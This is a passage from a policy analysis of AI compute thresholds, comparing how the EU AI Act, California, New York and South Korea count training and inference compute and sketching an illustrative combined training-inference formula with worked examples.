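Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thinks fell below that level but can't confidently rule out. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives the count as "over 30" as of June 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, 156 of which met its criteria for notable models.

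Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 raises the number of models above it nearly tenfold, or about 3.1-fold per order of magnitude. If the rise is the same for each order of magnitude, about 100 models were above 10^24 in mid-2025. Data on organisations suggests fewer. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found fewer than 20 organisations with models above 10^25 and fewer than 40 with models above 10^24. If the number of models also doubles between those thresholds, about 65 models were above 10^24 in mid-2025.

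The next table applies the even rise to a combined formula. Each cell gives the lowest training compute at which a model could cross the European threshold, and then the estimated number of models above that level in mid-2025.

| Plateau (times baseline) | k = 0.5 | k = 0.7 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 × 10^24, about 60 | 2.0 × 10^24, about 75 | 10^24, about 100 |
| 100 | 10^24, about 100 | 4.0 × 10^23, about 160 | 10^23, at least 324 |
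| 1,000 | 3.2 × 10^23, about 180 | 7.9 × 10^22, more than 324 | 10^22, more than 324 |

These numbers assume that every model keeps improving up to the plateau in the first column, but many won't. On the other hand, Epoch AI's databases miss many small models. They also group models that share a base, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1 count as one. Under a combined formula, they would need separate assessments because R1 can probably make better use of long reasoning.

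The counts are also out of date. During 2024, developers announced about two models a month above 10^25. At that pace, there would be roughly 70 by now, before any adjustment for inference.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, they forecast 45 to 148 models, with a median of 81. If a combined formula multiplied every model's training compute by ten, the number above California's threshold would rise from about 81 to about 165. They warn that these forecasts may differ from the number of models a law covers. Some models are never offered in the jurisdiction, and the AI Act may not apply to video generators or to models released before its duties began. Companies that modify someone else's model could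 add to the total.

Growth in training compute may soon affect which models are caught more than the formula does. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year. With k at 0.7, a year of that growth has the same effect in the formula as a tenfold increase in inference compute.

### Lowering the training threshold instead

A simpler response would be to lower the European threshold to 10^24 FLOP and leave inference out. By the estimates above, this would have added between 30 and 70 models in mid-2025. It would certainly catch five more of the eight models in the first table, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash up, but not gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-4B or EngGPT2.

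If every model has the same plateau, a combined formula has the same effect as a lower training threshold. With k at 0.7 and a plateau at 27 times the baseline, the highest possible multiplier is 10, so any model trained with at least 10^24 FLOP can cross the combined threshold. The regulator could get the same result without measuring inference by setting the training threshold at 10^24 FLOP.

The two rules give different results only when models plateau at different points. Suppose a developer trains two models with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each. One stops improving at 3 times its baseline and the other at 100 times. With k at 0.7, the first counts as at most 4.3 × 10^24 and the second as up to 5.0 × 10^25. The combined formula catches only the second, while the lower threshold catches both. This extra precision requires a plateau test on every model that might cross the threshold, possibly a hundred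 or more.

The lower threshold seems better as a first filter. Developers can check it before training, and including a model that plateaus early leads to some unnecessary paperwork and testing. A combined formula makes more sense if the duties are heavy, or if small models with very late plateaus are common.

Some experts would instead raise the threshold, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation to raise the European figure to 10^26. With a combined formula and k at 0.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would then cross the threshold at 28 times its baseline and gpt-oss-120b at 74 times. The higher threshold would exempt both models in ordinary use but still cover the heavy use that worries Ord. It would also be closer to the aim of Erben and colleagues, who want thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A threshold that moves with the largest training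 run would also limit the number of models covered. Kumar and Manning expect a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within one order of magnitude of that run.

### Wrongly caught and wrongly missed

The European threshold is meant to identify models that match the most advanced ones. Each rule catches some models that fall short of that standard and misses some that meet it. The examples below are judgements based on published scores and estimated training compute, not regulators' findings.

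| Rule | Wrongly caught | Wrongly missed |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^25 | GPT-4o (estimated 3.8 × 10^25), since overtaken by smaller models | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (estimated 4.3 × 10^24) |
| Training above 10^24 | gpt-oss-120b (estimated 4.9 × 10^24), going by OpenAI's risk tests | Qwen3-4B (estimated 8.6 × 10^23) with many combined attempts |
| Combined, at the top effort setting | A model that writes more at high effort but does no better | Qwen3-4B again, because users add the attempts themselves |
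| Combined, at the plateau | gpt-oss-20b for health advice, if its plateau comes from mathematics | A strong model that needs little extra inference |

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" level of risk. If OpenAI is right, catching the model would be a false alarm, but a minor one, since the main result would be another round of tests like these.

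The two gpt-oss models also show how a single total can mislead. Under the formula with k at 0.7, the smaller model needs about 23 times its baseline inference to make up for having a ninth of the larger model's training compute. On AIME 2025, it made up the difference with one step up in effort, scoring 72.1 percent at medium effort against the larger model's 50.4 percent at low. On HealthBench, it scored only 42.5 at high effort, while the larger model scored 53.0 at low. The formula can therefore underrate the smaller model in mathematics and overrate it in medicine.

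DeepSeek-V4-Flash is closer to the case the formula was designed for. DeepSeek reports that, with a larger thinking budget, it does about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tasks, although it trails on knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks. With k at 0.7, about seven times its baseline inference compute would make up for the difference in training compute.

A combined formula can't correct for better training methods. gpt-oss-20b scored 40.4 on HealthBench at low effort, against 32.0 for GPT-4o, which had about 70 times as much training compute by these estimates. Extra inference can explain little of that gap. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash's base model is comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and V4.1-Flash had less than half the estimated training compute. If both ran at twice their baselines with k at 0.7, V4-Pro would count as 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and V4.1-Flash as 7.0 × 10^24,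 so the formula would catch only V4-Pro.

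## What do existing laws count as training compute?

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated pre-training compute is about 3 percent below the European threshold, so whether the model crosses it depends on what else counts as training. This question is hardest to settle for reasoning models, because much of their later training consists of inference.

None of the laws below counts inference after release, but at least the EU counts some inference during training, because the AI Act's preamble includes the generation of training data in training compute. Ansari's description of the EU, US and British thresholds as not addressing inference is therefore only partly right, at least for the EU.

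| Law | Threshold (operations) | Does inference during training count? | Does inference after release count? | Could an agency add it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Yes, if it generates private training data | No | Perhaps, as a separate indicator |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Probably, in reinforcement learning; unclear for other generated data | No | No, only recommend it |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Much as in California | No | Probably not |
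| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Not specified | No | Probably not, though the government can change the number |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Not specified | No | Yes, while it was in force |

### The AI Act's wording

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* applies the threshold to the "cumulative amount of computation used for" a model's training, but doesn't define training. The Service Desk's *Recital 111*, which is part of the Act's preamble, includes everything a developer does "prior to deployment" to make the model more capable. Its examples are fine-tuning, pre-training and producing synthetic data.

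Synthetic data is training material written by a model, so producing it uses inference compute. A recital can't create a duty by itself, but courts use recitals to interpret articles. If a court follows the recital on synthetic data, training compute includes inference that helps prepare a model for release, but not inference by its users.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain more detailed counting rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

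Under the guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The guidelines interpret the Act's phrase "used for its training" and can't extend the Act beyond it, so this rule shouldn't be read to include the compute for a user's 10,000 attempts at a problem, even though extra attempts also make the system more capable.

### Counting generated data

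If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed them all to find those ten. Suppose a model with P parameters writes 100 solutions of T tokens each and then trains on ten of them:

generating: 100 × T × 2P = 200PT

training: 10 × T × 6P = 60PT

total: 260PT

The usual training formula covers only the 60PT, or 23 percent of the total. The Commission lets providers use that formula or estimate compute from their hardware. A hardware estimate includes the compute used for generation if it covers the chips that did the generating, but a provider that uses the formula has to add that compute separately.

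The counting rules don't mention reinforcement learning, but providers probably have to include it. The model's attempts are private data that it generates for its own training, and failed attempts count along with successful ones. The rules exempt the compute used to train a reward model, which scores the attempts, but not the compute used to run it, so that should count too under the general rule.

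The rules treat teacher models similarly. When a large model generates private training data for a smaller one, the compute used to generate the data counts toward the smaller model's total, but the compute used to train the large model does not. The Commission's position is between that of Casper and colleagues, who would count both, and that of Erben and colleagues, who would exclude the compute used to generate data that any developer could reuse.

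The first of two gaps is that the compute used to generate data doesn't count if the data is publicly accessible, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. This exemption makes sense for a developer who collects text from the web, but not for one who published the data. In the earlier example of a model that generates a million long answers to train a smaller one, all 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP would count if the developer kept the answers private, but apparently none would if the developer put them online.

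The second gap is that the guidelines don't explain how to distinguish discarded samples, which count, from experiments in generating data "that fail and whose results are discarded", which are exempt. Suppose a developer generates ten batches of solutions, using 10^23 FLOP for each, and trains on one batch. The developer would have to count 10^24 FLOP if the ten batches were one project, but only 10^23 FLOP if they were ten experiments and nine failed.

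Estimates also need to be accurate only to within 30 percent, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be over the threshold. Erben and colleagues would have let providers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together use less than 20 percent of training compute. By an estimate they cite, DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of R1's training compute on the later stages that taught it to reason, so the exemption could have covered nearly all of a model's reasoning training.

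The Commission uses a narrower count for its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which it generally treats a model that can generate language as "general-purpose". For models without systemic risk, it counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, which may exclude all compute used to generate training data.

### Training after release

The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, whether before or after release, although the words "prior to deployment" suggest that the count stops at release. Providers below the threshold have to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life, and a model could cross the threshold months after launch if its developer kept training it.

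This could bring some deployment compute into the total. Suppose a model with 10^11 active parameters generates 10^12 tokens a day for customers, which takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP over 100 days. The developer then trains the model further on the best 1 percent of those answers. Counting only the compute used to generate the chosen answers adds 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2 percent of the European threshold, while counting the compute for all the answers adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or twice the threshold.

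The smaller figure seems right. The rule on discarded data is about samples that a developer generates to choose among them, whereas these answers were written for customers. But the guidelines don't cover this case, and companies that train models on their users' conversations will need to know which figure to use.

A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For gpt-oss-120b, which took an estimated 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a third is about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

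When a developer builds on existing weights, the compute used to train the original model also counts toward the new model's total. Training gpt-oss-120b with another 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore bring the total above 10^25, even though neither stage exceeds that alone.

Running a model for longer uses no training compute, so it never meets the one-third test. In principle, the Commission cares whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it calls the compute figure only indicative. But building an elaborate search system around an unchanged model may not count as modifying it.

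### Could the Commission add inference itself?

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block but don't have to approve. It could therefore lower the threshold to 10^24 FLOP, or raise it to 10^26 as Erben and colleagues recommend, without new legislation.

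It is less clear whether the Commission could add inference compute. Its Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, mentions "additional thresholds" as a possible change. Article 51(3) gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware only as examples of developments that might justify an update. Under Recital 111, thresholds should be strong predictors of capability and can take into account how a provider will offer the model and how many people it may affect.

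However, the threshold in Article 51(2) measures computation used for training. Replacing it with a combined formula would change what the law measures, not just the level of the threshold. The EU's treaties let delegated acts change only the non-essential parts of a law, and a court could well decide that the choice of measure is essential.

A safer approach would leave the training threshold alone and add a second indicator of high-impact capabilities, such as performance at a high inference budget. The drawback is that the presumption that a model has these capabilities currently depends only on training compute. Without a presumption, the Commission might have to show that each model has them, whereas today the provider has to show that its model doesn't.

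The threshold has not changed so far. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, although inference would fit most easily into those criteria. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, despite calls from experts and governments.

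The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the law dealt with problems such as missing technical standards and postponed some of the rules for high-risk systems. It did not change Article 51, and the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the same power to amend it.

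### Designation and rebuttal

The Commission can also, without changing the threshold, designate any general-purpose model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces in part, include the number of parameters, the data and the training compute. Recital 111 adds the number of users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use.

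Inference compute isn't on the list, but the other criteria could cover its effects. The European Commission accepts that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding", where scaffolding means the software people build around a model. If Ord's model, trained with 10^24 FLOP, matched frontier models when it ran for long enough, the Commission could use that evidence to designate it as a model with systemic risk. The provider's extra duties would start when it learned of the decision, and it could ask for a reassessment after six months.

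Inference can also matter when a provider whose model crosses the threshold tries to avoid the duties by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission wants actual or forecast benchmark results as evidence, and strongly advises providers to describe the expected tool use and context length. But it sets no inference budget for the benchmarks, so a provider could make a model like gpt-oss-20b look much weaker than it is by reporting only its scores at low reasoning effort.

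If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially. A new search method that greatly improved the model's scores might count as such a change, since the Commission would have based its decision on the old scores.

### The United States and South Korea

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. In reinforcement learning, a model has to generate attempts to learn from, so the compute used to generate them should count.

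California's law doesn't mention synthetic data. The European rules do, but they don't mention reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer uses 1.5 × 10^25 operations to generate private training data and 9 × 10^25 to train a model on it. Under the Commission's method, the total is 1.05 × 10^26. In California, the developer could argue that generating the data came before the training run and so doesn't count, which would leave the model under the state's threshold.

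The word "integer" may also matter more for inference than for training, because developers often convert a finished model to integer arithmetic to make it cheaper to run. A combined formula that counted only floating-point operations could miss much of the model's inference compute.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definition of a covered model, but the department can't change the definition itself. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify whether it does. Both considerations favour training compute over any measure that depends on how customers use the model.

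New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a more unusual definition. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, as well as smaller models trained on such a model's outputs, if the smaller model's own compute cost more than $5 million. A developer who used a frontier model to teach a small one could have been covered without anyone counting the inference involved. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act gives oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but agencies can't normally change a law's definitions through rulemaking, so adding inference would probably take another vote by the legislature.

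President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, was the most flexible. It required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These figures were provisional, and the order told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, so the department could have added a measure of inference by regulation. The department's proposed rule of September 2024 defined training broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, went back to a threshold of 10^26 training operations.

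South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, refers to the cumulative compute used for training but leaves the threshold to a presidential decree. The decree sets it at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is. The government can therefore change the number without going back to parliament. Counting inference after release would be harder, because the act itself specifies training.

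### Inference in the duties

Inference matters in the EU once a model has crossed the threshold. Providers can show they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those who sign its safety and security chapter agree to consider the computing resources available at inference time when they assess a model's risks.

They also agree to test models with methods that bring out their full abilities, including adjusting inference compute. Evaluators must have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. This is close to a plateau test, but the code sets no minimum number of tokens or attempts. Some models in McFadyen and colleagues' hacking tests were still improving at the largest budgets, so two companies could follow the code in good faith and reach different conclusions about similar models.

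Technical standards could eventually set a budget, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked Europe's standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. The testing duties apply only to models the law already treats as posing systemic risk, so the developer of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has no legal duty to find out what the model can do with 10,000 times more inference unless the Commission designates it first.

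## How could a combined formula be written into law?

Developers can't comply with the formula C_tr × (I / I0)^k until a law defines each term and specifies who must do the calculation and when.

### The drafting choices

Training compute is the easiest term to define, because a new law can start from the existing law's definition. The combined figure should also supplement the training threshold instead of replacing it. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would then keep their duties whatever the inference results, and nobody would have to test those models to find out whether the duties apply.

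The number of tokens a model uses per task at its default setting is a good starting point for the reference inference budget, because compute per token then cancels out. But the developer chooses the default, and a default that uses more tokens makes heavy use look less exceptional. The law can limit this effect by capping the reference budget.

Since k seems to differ between tasks, a short table with one value for each area of risk would be better than a single value. One decimal place is enough, as a value like 0.71 would imply more precision than the experiments have.

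The formula needs a cap at the model's plateau, so that wasted tokens don't count. An outer limit on the inference counted is also useful, because small developers would then know that they don't have to test anything. If the highest k in the table is 0.7 and the law doesn't count inference beyond 1,000 times the reference budget, a model trained with less than 7.9 × 10^22 FLOP can't reach the European threshold. Lawmakers could round this up and exempt all models below 10^23 FLOP. By the mid-2025 counts, about 290 models would lie between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP and need testing. An outer limit of 100 times the reference budget would cut that to roughly 130, but it would also exclude most of the ten-thousandfold increase that worries Ord.

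The timing is harder because a developer can't measure the plateau before training. Erben and colleagues list six points in a model's development at which the developer knows progressively more about its final training compute. They recommend that developers notify the regulator once they have fixed the design and committed the chips, which they estimate happens a few days to four weeks before training. By then the developer knows C_tr fairly well, and it could file a forecast of the plateau based on its previous model. Erben and colleagues mention a similar idea, in which developers predict test results before the full training run to show that they understand how the model will behave.

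The real measurement can happen only once the model exists, but it should happen before the company uses the model internally or releases it. Ord points out that the European threshold triggers oversight only when a model goes on the EU market, so a company could privately use a much more capable system without outsiders knowing.

Some models will also need to be measured again later. *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, covers computers that the manufacturer can speed up later for a fee. The exporter rates such a computer as shipped and recalculates if somebody unlocks the extra speed. If a computer has several modes, the exporter rates the fastest one. An AI law could similarly require a new test when a developer raises a model's top reasoning setting.

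Most of the duties have to fall on the developer, because nobody else can test the model before release. But Goemans and colleagues note that outside companies have built systems for finding software vulnerabilities on top of other developers' models. It would be unfair to hold a developer responsible for every such system, and absurd to make every business customer run plateau tests. A narrower duty could apply to companies that sell a system that clearly beats the developer's best reported result. These companies will often know that their system does so, because they run benchmarks to advertise their products.

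SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a broader category for altered models. As Pistillo and Villalobos explain, it included copies of a regulated model combined with other software. The original model already had to be over the threshold, so the category would have left out a system built on a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, however well it performed.

### An illustrative clause

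The clause below is this reference's own. It doesn't come from any law or proposal, and its numbers are placeholders.

> **1. Scope.** The duties in this Part apply to a model's developer if the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. If training compute is between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, the duties for a risk area listed in the Annex apply when the model's training-equivalent compute for that area exceeds 10^25 FLOP.
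>
> **2. Formula.** Training-equivalent compute equals training compute × M^k. The Annex sets k for each area. Training compute includes inference that the developer or a connected company used to generate training data, even if it has published the data.
>
> **3. Reference budget.** The reference budget is the average number of tokens the model uses per Annex task at its default setting, or 5,000 tokens, whichever is lower.
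>
> **4. Multiple.** M is the largest tested multiple of the reference budget, up to 1,000, at which the model scores at least two percentage points higher than it does with a tenth of the tokens. If no multiple qualifies, M is 1. Testers must use the best method listed in the Annex and count all calls, attempts and discarded work.
>
> **5. Timing.** The developer must forecast M before training and measure it before releasing the model or using it internally for anything but testing. It must measure M again within 60 days after it raises the model's top setting or the agency adds a method to the Annex.
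>
> **6. Systems.** A company that supplies a system built on the model must notify the agency if it knows, or should know, that the system scores at least five points higher in any Annex area than the developer's best reported result.
>
> **7. Avoidance.** When applying this Part, the agency may treat calls, companies or models as one if they work toward the same result.

The earlier model has 70 billion parameters and was trained with 10^24 FLOP. Suppose it uses 2,000 tokens per task at its default setting, and the Annex sets k at 0.7 for hacking and 0.5 for biology. The scores in this table are invented.

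| Tokens per task | Multiple of reference budget | Hacking score | Biology score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 20,000 | 10 | 31% | 46% |
| 200,000 | 100 | 39% | 46% |
| 2 million | 1,000 | 40% | 46% |

In hacking, the last increase worth at least two points takes the model to 200,000 tokens, so M is 100:

10^24 × 100^0.7 = 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP

In biology no increase is worth two points, so M is 1 and the total stays at 10^24. The developer therefore takes on the duties for hacking, such as security testing and protecting the model against theft, but not those for biology.

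The ceiling in paragraph 3 matters if the developer chooses a long default. With a default of 20,000 tokens and no ceiling, M for hacking would be 10 and the total would be 5.0 × 10^24, which is under the threshold. The ceiling lowers the reference budget to 5,000 tokens, which raises M to 40 and the total to 1.3 × 10^25.

A weakness of paragraph 4 is that a one-point difference in a test score can greatly change the result. If the model had scored 41 percent instead of 40 with 2 million tokens, M would have been 1,000 and the total 1.3 × 10^26. On a test with 500 tasks, chance can easily move a score near 40 percent by two points between runs. Averaging twenty runs would reduce this to about half a point. Twenty runs at the largest budget would take about 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual estimate of compute per token, or 0.3 percent of the model's training compute, so the law can reasonably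 require them.

The two-point rule also depends on which tasks the test contains. If they are all too hard for the model to solve at any budget, M is 1, which the agency could mistake for an early plateau. The agency would have to choose a set of tasks that current models can solve only in part, and replace the tasks as models improve.

### Three legal forms

A legislature could put the clause and all its numbers in the statute, make the result a presumption that the developer can rebut with test results, or keep the formula and its numbers in a technical annex that an agency revises. These options differ most in what happens when a number turns out to be wrong.

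Suppose the law sets k for hacking at 0.7 and better experiments later show that it should have been 0.4. The model in the example really performs like one trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so it shouldn't be over the threshold.

With a fixed formula, the developer keeps the extra duties until the legislature acts. But this option also gives the developer the most certainty, because anyone with the same training figure and test scores reaches the same answer. The developer can work out before training what value of M would put the model over the threshold, and that value won't change during training. A fixed formula suits quantities that stay constant, but k seems likely to change.

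Even agencies can take a long time to replace a formula. The United States used one called Composite Theoretical Performance to control computer exports from 1991 until 2006. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that the formula had come to give cheap, widely available machines too high a rating compared with the specialised ones most important to national security. The government assessed the problem in 2004, proposed a new control level to other countries in April 2005, got their agreement that December and brought in the replacement in April 2006. A similar delay for AI would be longer than the time some models spend on the market.

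A rebuttable presumption lets the developer correct the error, for example by showing that, with the budget set by the law, its model is no better at hacking than models well below the threshold. The EU already has a presumption of this kind for training compute. But the developer is less sure of its final status, which depends on whether the regulator accepts the evidence. Erben and colleagues also point out that the presumption would be hard to rebut before training, when there is no model to test and the developer could do little more than compare the design with existing models.

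The bigger problem is that rebuttal can only remove duties. If k is too low, dangerous models fall below the threshold, and no developer will volunteer evidence that its own model should have more duties. The regulator therefore needs a separate power to designate models, as in the EU. The law also needs rules for the developer's evidence, since a developer rebutting the presumption benefits if its model scores low on tests. It should set the inference budget for these tests and let the regulator repeat them.

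An early draft of SB 1047 used a performance test instead of an exchange rate between training and inference compute. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it covered models that could reasonably be expected to have "similar or greater performance" on common benchmarks compared with a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That wording could have covered a small model with a large inference budget, although it didn't mention inference or specify how long a model should run during the benchmarks. Developers would also have had to guess which 2024 model to use for the comparison. The final bill replaced this test with thresholds of 10^26 operations and a cost of more than $100 million, which are much easier to check but wouldn't cover the small model.

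An annex lets the agency correct errors in either direction by raising or lowering k. But it gives developers less certainty, because training runs often take two to six months and a revision could change a model's status halfway through. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the training threshold twice a year and publishing non-binding forecasts of future levels, so that developers can plan. They warn that companies may time their projects around the reviews, or disclose information selectively to influence them. An annex of exchange rates would encourage the same behaviour, and the companies would hold most of the data.

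The legislature can keep some control. For the 2006 change, US law required the president to report to Congress 60 days before adjusting the performance level above which computers exported to certain countries needed a licence. An AI law could similarly delay changes to k, with an exception for emergencies. In the EU, new legislation would probably have to include the annex, since the Commission's existing power to amend the threshold may not cover a new measure.

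| Form | Certainty | Knowing one's status before release | Cost of a wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | High | Yes, once the developer has tested the model | Lasts until the legislature amends the law |
| Rebuttable presumption | Lower, since the regulator weighs the evidence | Provisional until the regulator decides | Small for a model wrongly caught, large for one wrongly missed |
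| Technical annex | High between revisions | Yes, unless a revision intervenes | Lasts until the next revision |

The best arrangement is probably to put the shape of the formula in the statute, put the values of k and the tests in an annex, and provide a right to rebut the result. The illustrative clause has the first two parts but would need another paragraph for rebuttal.

### Exchange rates that already exist in law

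Lawmakers have fixed exchange rates between unlike quantities before. The formula that replaced Composite Theoretical Performance is a good example. Adjusted Peak Performance adds up the peak speed of every processor in a computer and gives each kind of processor a weight:

APP = W1 × R1 + W2 × R2 + … + Wn × Rn

R is the number of high-precision operations a processor can do per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to long lists of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. Three non-vector processors therefore count the same as one vector processor if all four have the same peak speed. The weights reflect the share of peak speed that each kind of processor reached on real applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls 0.3 "a rough approximation" and acknowledges that efficiency varies widely between systems.

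A rough weight was good enough because the rest of the calculation was easy. According to the bureau's guide, a rating system for exports must be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and able to produce a single number for each computer. Exporters can usually find the inputs in the manufacturer's published material and don't have to run a benchmark. Intel publishes the ratings of its own processors. People can also identify a vector processor by counting, since the definition requires at least two vector units and eight vector registers with room for 64 numbers each.

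The formula it replaced had lost these qualities. Some calculations needed confidential details of a computer's design, and even experts who had those details disagreed about the answer. The old formula also counted operations on short numbers, which could double how powerful ordinary machines appeared to be for scientific work. Officials considered adding memory speed or the speed of connections between processors to the new formula. Each addition was hard to define or needed more confidential data, so they accepted a cruder measure that people could apply.

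The rules for AI chips use another exchange rate. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, defines a chip's Total Processing Performance as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of combined multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions, and the 2 in the formula counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. One 16-bit operation therefore counts as two 8-bit operations. This ratio is a convention, so nobody has to measure it. If a chip's formats give different TPPs, the highest is used.

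Regulators sometimes set a separate limit for each measure instead of combining them into one score. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, made it easier to get a licence to sell some chips to China. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. With separate limits, nobody has to decide how much arithmetic a gigabyte of bandwidth is worth. The rule also requires an independent US laboratory to test a sample of the chips before export. A plateau test by an outside laboratory would follow the same principle but take more work.

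Climate law has perhaps the best-known exchange rates. To count methane and carbon dioxide together, regulators multiply each tonne of methane by its global warming potential, which compares the heat that the two gases trap over a set period, usually 100 years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a UN body that assesses climate research, publishes the values, and governments copy them into tables in their own rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency originally used 21 for methane in its emissions reporting rules, then changed it to 25 in 2013 and to 28 in 2024.

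Such revisions can change which facilities must report. A facility that emits 950 tonnes of methane a year counts as emitting 23,750 tonnes of carbon dioxide at the older rate of 25, and 26,600 at the newer rate of 28. If it emits nothing else, the revision puts it over a 25,000-tonne reporting threshold even though its emissions have not changed. Companies can cope with this because the changes are modest and come years apart.

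The rate for methane also contains a policy choice. The scientific assessment that gave methane a value of 28 over 100 years gave it 84 over 20 years, because most of it leaves the air within a couple of decades. Governments agreed to use 100 years, which made everyone's figures comparable. The reference budget in a combined formula is a similar choice. Researchers can measure what happens when a model uses ten times as many tokens, but deciding how many tokens count as "ordinary" is a matter of policy.

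In other respects, k is a much worse candidate. A tonne of methane has the same effect whoever releases it, and a chip's peak speed doesn't depend on the customer, but the value of extra inference varies with the task, the model and the method. The evidence for that value comes from a few experiments that weren't designed to set legal rates, and there is no equivalent of the climate panel to settle disagreements. M is also harder to measure than the inputs to the chip formula, which are on the chip's data sheet, because it requires a long test on a finished model.

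The problem is worse because k is an exponent, so an error in it matters more the longer a model runs, as the figures for gpt-oss-20b showed. By contrast, if the correct weight for ordinary processors were 0.4 instead of 0.3, every computer made from them would get a rating 25 percent too low, whatever its size.

This doesn't rule out a legal exchange rate, since Adjusted Peak Performance also averaged over very different applications. But it means a law would need to be revised more often than the climate rules and should attach only modest duties to a result that depends on a large M.

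### Does another tier blur the line?

A developer today can compare one total with one threshold. Ord proposes a lower threshold for models trained to use a lot of inference, which would avoid the need for k, but he worries that it would "blur the clear demarcation lines that make current frameworks effective".

A rule with several tiers can still be clear if each tier has a numerical boundary. The 2023 chip rules require a licence for many exports of data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. They also require one if the TPP is at least 1,600 and the chip's performance density, its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. This is more complicated than a single limit, but an exporter can still use the data sheet to tell whether a chip meets either test. Ord's lower tier is less clear because it depends on whether a developer has trained a model "to enable high-inference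 deployment", which could describe almost any recent model.

A combined formula can take the same stepped form. With k at 0.7 and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the formula gives these steps:

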